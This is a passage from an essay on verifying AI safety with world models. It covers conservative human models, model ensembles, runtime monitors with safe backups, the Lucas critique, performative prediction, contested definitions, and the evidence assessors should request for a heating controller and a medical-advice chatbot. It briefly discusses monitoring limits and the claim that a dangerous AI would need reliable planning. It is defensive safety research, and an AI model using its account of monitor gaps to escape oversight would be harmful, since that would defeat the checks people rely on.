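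A conservative model doesn't need to be precise. Nobody can predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but no one runs faster than 13 metres per second, so a pedestrian 30 metres from a car's path can't reach it within two seconds, whatever they intend. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way in general. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for each. This works well when physical limits keep the set small. The reader of a chatbot's answer can do almost anything with it, so if the set were wide enough to be safe, the verifier would probably reject most useful answers.

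Instead of one world model, a verifier can also use many. If harm has probability at most p in every model in a set, and the set contains an adequate model with probability at least 1 − δ, then

P(harm) ≤ p + δ

δ is hard to justify. A thousand models of the store with different heater strengths fail together if none includes a customer's portable heater. Data can help choose among the models but may not reveal what they all lack.

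Monitoring can reveal some of these omissions while the system runs. When observations contradict the model, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Suppose the store is 10 degrees below its limit and the monitor reads the thermometers every hour. A fault that adds 3 degrees an hour is detected in time, but one that adds 12 ruins the stock before the next reading. Instead of an accurate model, monitoring requires a limit on how fast things can go wrong and a working backup. These are often easier to establish for machines. But if bad advice does its damage years later, the monitor has nothing to detect until then.

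Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the charge that the world is too complex. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. I find this only partly convincing. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier needs to bound the results of everything the system might do. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be inspectable by people, and it can ignore harms that don't affect the plan.

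They add that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and a good reason to build one, but some strategies assume less than others. For example, keeping an AI away from a laboratory requires fewer assumptions than predicting what it would do there.

A more remote worry is that physics may change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro thinks current theory is secure for everyday conditions, and wants systems that people can update. For a heater controller, he is surely right, because a window left out of the model is a more likely source of error than a gap in current physics.

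### When people respond to the policy

Unlike air, people notice policies and adjust to them, so a relation found in past data may fail once someone relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He was criticizing the practice of estimating relations between economic quantities from past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies.

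A simplified example involves inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, so people expect 2%. The records then fit the coarse equation

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

This predicts that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. The prediction is correct if the central bank produces 6% inflation as a surprise. But if the bank announces a permanent policy of 6% and people believe it, they expect 6%, and unemployment stays at 5%.

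The two policies are different fine interventions that both translate to "set inflation to 6". They lead to different coarse outcomes, so the agreement condition fails. Any model with only these two variables is wrong by at least one percentage point for one of the policies. A short experiment wouldn't help, because it would measure the effect of the surprise.

Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive people's behaviour from that. In the example, adding expected inflation as a variable is enough if the model also describes how a policy changes expectations. Causal abstraction can show that a variable is missing only after someone has thought of it and written down a fine model that contains it.

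People can also respond to the model's own predictions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more when it considers them risky, and higher charges make them more likely to default. For some group of borrowers, let

actual default rate = 0.1 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Before the bank used any predictions, 10% of the group defaulted, and a model fitted to those records predicts 10%. Once the bank uses the model, the default rate rises to 15%. If the bank refits the model, it predicts 15%, which raises the default rate to 17.5%. With further refits, the prediction and the default rate both approach 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome it helps to cause.

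Here the coarse model C is itself a part of the fine system, so the agreement condition has C on both sides:

τ(Fine(u, i, with C in use)) = C(κ(u), ω(i))

A model that satisfied this condition before anyone used it can violate it once in use. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, and they prove that repeated refitting leads to such a model when people's reactions are weak enough. In the example, each percentage-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by half a point. If it moved the outcome by more than a full point, refitting would drive the prediction and the outcome further apart.

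Stability doesn't imply safety. Suppose the specification allows at most 15% of the group to default. The first model meets this limit on paper and in its first round of use. The stable model is accurate, but under it twice as many borrowers default as before the bank made predictions. A verifier therefore has to check that the specification holds when people use the model, for later versions as well as the first.

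Sometimes no published prediction can be right. If people avoid a beach whenever the forecast says it will be crowded, and go whenever it says it will be quiet, either forecast will be wrong. A forecast that gives a probability can be accurate if people's response varies gradually with the stated probability, but finding the right probability requires knowing how people will respond.

AI systems that control machines can face the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. A million safe miles might then be weak evidence that the next million will be safe, even if the cars stay the same.

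### Categories that mix levels of description

In a model of people, it can be unclear which variables are coarse and which are fine. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for race. To find out whether an applicant's race caused an employer to reject them, an analyst might put race, neighbourhood and schooling into one model, then change race while holding the others fixed. But if race is socially constructed, it may partly consist of features like neighbourhood and schooling. In that case, the intervention has no counterpart in the fine model, like trying to change one of two overlapping pixel counts without changing the other.

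The paper treats race as a coarse variable that summarises finer features, and requires the analyst to say which ones. Suppose an employer rejects everyone from a certain neighbourhood. If neighbourhood is one of those features, the employer's rule responds directly to race. If it is a separate variable that race influences, the rejections are an indirect effect of race. Hiring records alone can't settle which description is right, because the choice depends partly on what race is. Mossé and colleagues want analysts to state their choice openly so that others can challenge it on empirical or moral grounds.

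A specification that forbids racial discrimination is therefore incomplete without a choice of definition. The same is probably true for misinformation or manipulation. A verifier could prove a theorem under either definition, but people who disagree about the definition would still disagree about whether the system is safe.

### What an assessor should ask to see

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what will happen from justifying confidence that a system stays safe. A model may predict well because it has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An assessor also needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety, and at what point the safety claim stops applying. Developers can show much more of this for some systems than for others.

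A heating controller in a closed building is close to the best case. An assessor should ask for:

- **The full list of actions**, with the physical reason why the controller has no others, such as the wiring or the absence of a network connection.
- **A check that harm is visible.** If one hot room can ruin the stock, a model of the mean temperature is adequate only with a stricter limit.
- **The chain of models down to measurements**, with an error bound for each link and the actions for which it holds. For self-driving vehicles, Omohundro similarly wants a formal model of every relevant level, with certificates that a machine can check.
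- **Trials at the extremes**, chosen by somebody who is trying to make the model fail. These should include one heater at full power, open doors and a power cut.
- **The written assumptions**, each with a lock, a sensor or a person responsible for it.
- **The fastest plausible failure**, compared with the time that the monitor and the backup need, and a demonstration that the backup works.
- **The changes that cancel the proof**, such as a new heater or a software update that gives the controller another tool.

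Now take an AI that advises people about diet and medicines. Its outputs are sentences, and each reader decides what to do with them. "Lower your total cholesterol" is as ambiguous as the old experiments were, because a reader can follow it by lowering LDL, HDL or both. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot's advice harmless would require a very detailed world model. Dickson makes a similar objection about misinformation: the developer can't know in advance whose mind to model. An assessor should ask for different things here:

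- **What the theorem is about.** A developer may be able to prove that the system never recommends more than the licensed dose of a drug. That is a claim about the text, and the evidence that such text prevents harm lies outside the proof.
- **What people did after reading the advice**, including those who misunderstood it, followed half of it or passed it on to someone else.
- **Randomised trials with people like the future users**, which measure health as well as satisfaction and last long enough for harm to appear.
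- **Results at more than one scale.** Advice to buy a scarce medicine may help a hundred people and cause a shortage if a million follow it.
- **Accuracy after release**, for each version of the model, since the advice changes the data that developers use to train the next one.
- **The contested definitions**, who chose them, and whether the conclusion survives a reasonable alternative.
- **The findings that would make the developer withdraw the claim**, written down before the release.

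A competent engineering firm could probably assemble most of the first list before anyone turned the controller on. Much of the second list can't exist until many people have used the system, so the developer has to release it in stages, to groups small enough that a mistake is tolerable, and wait for the results of each stage before starting the next.
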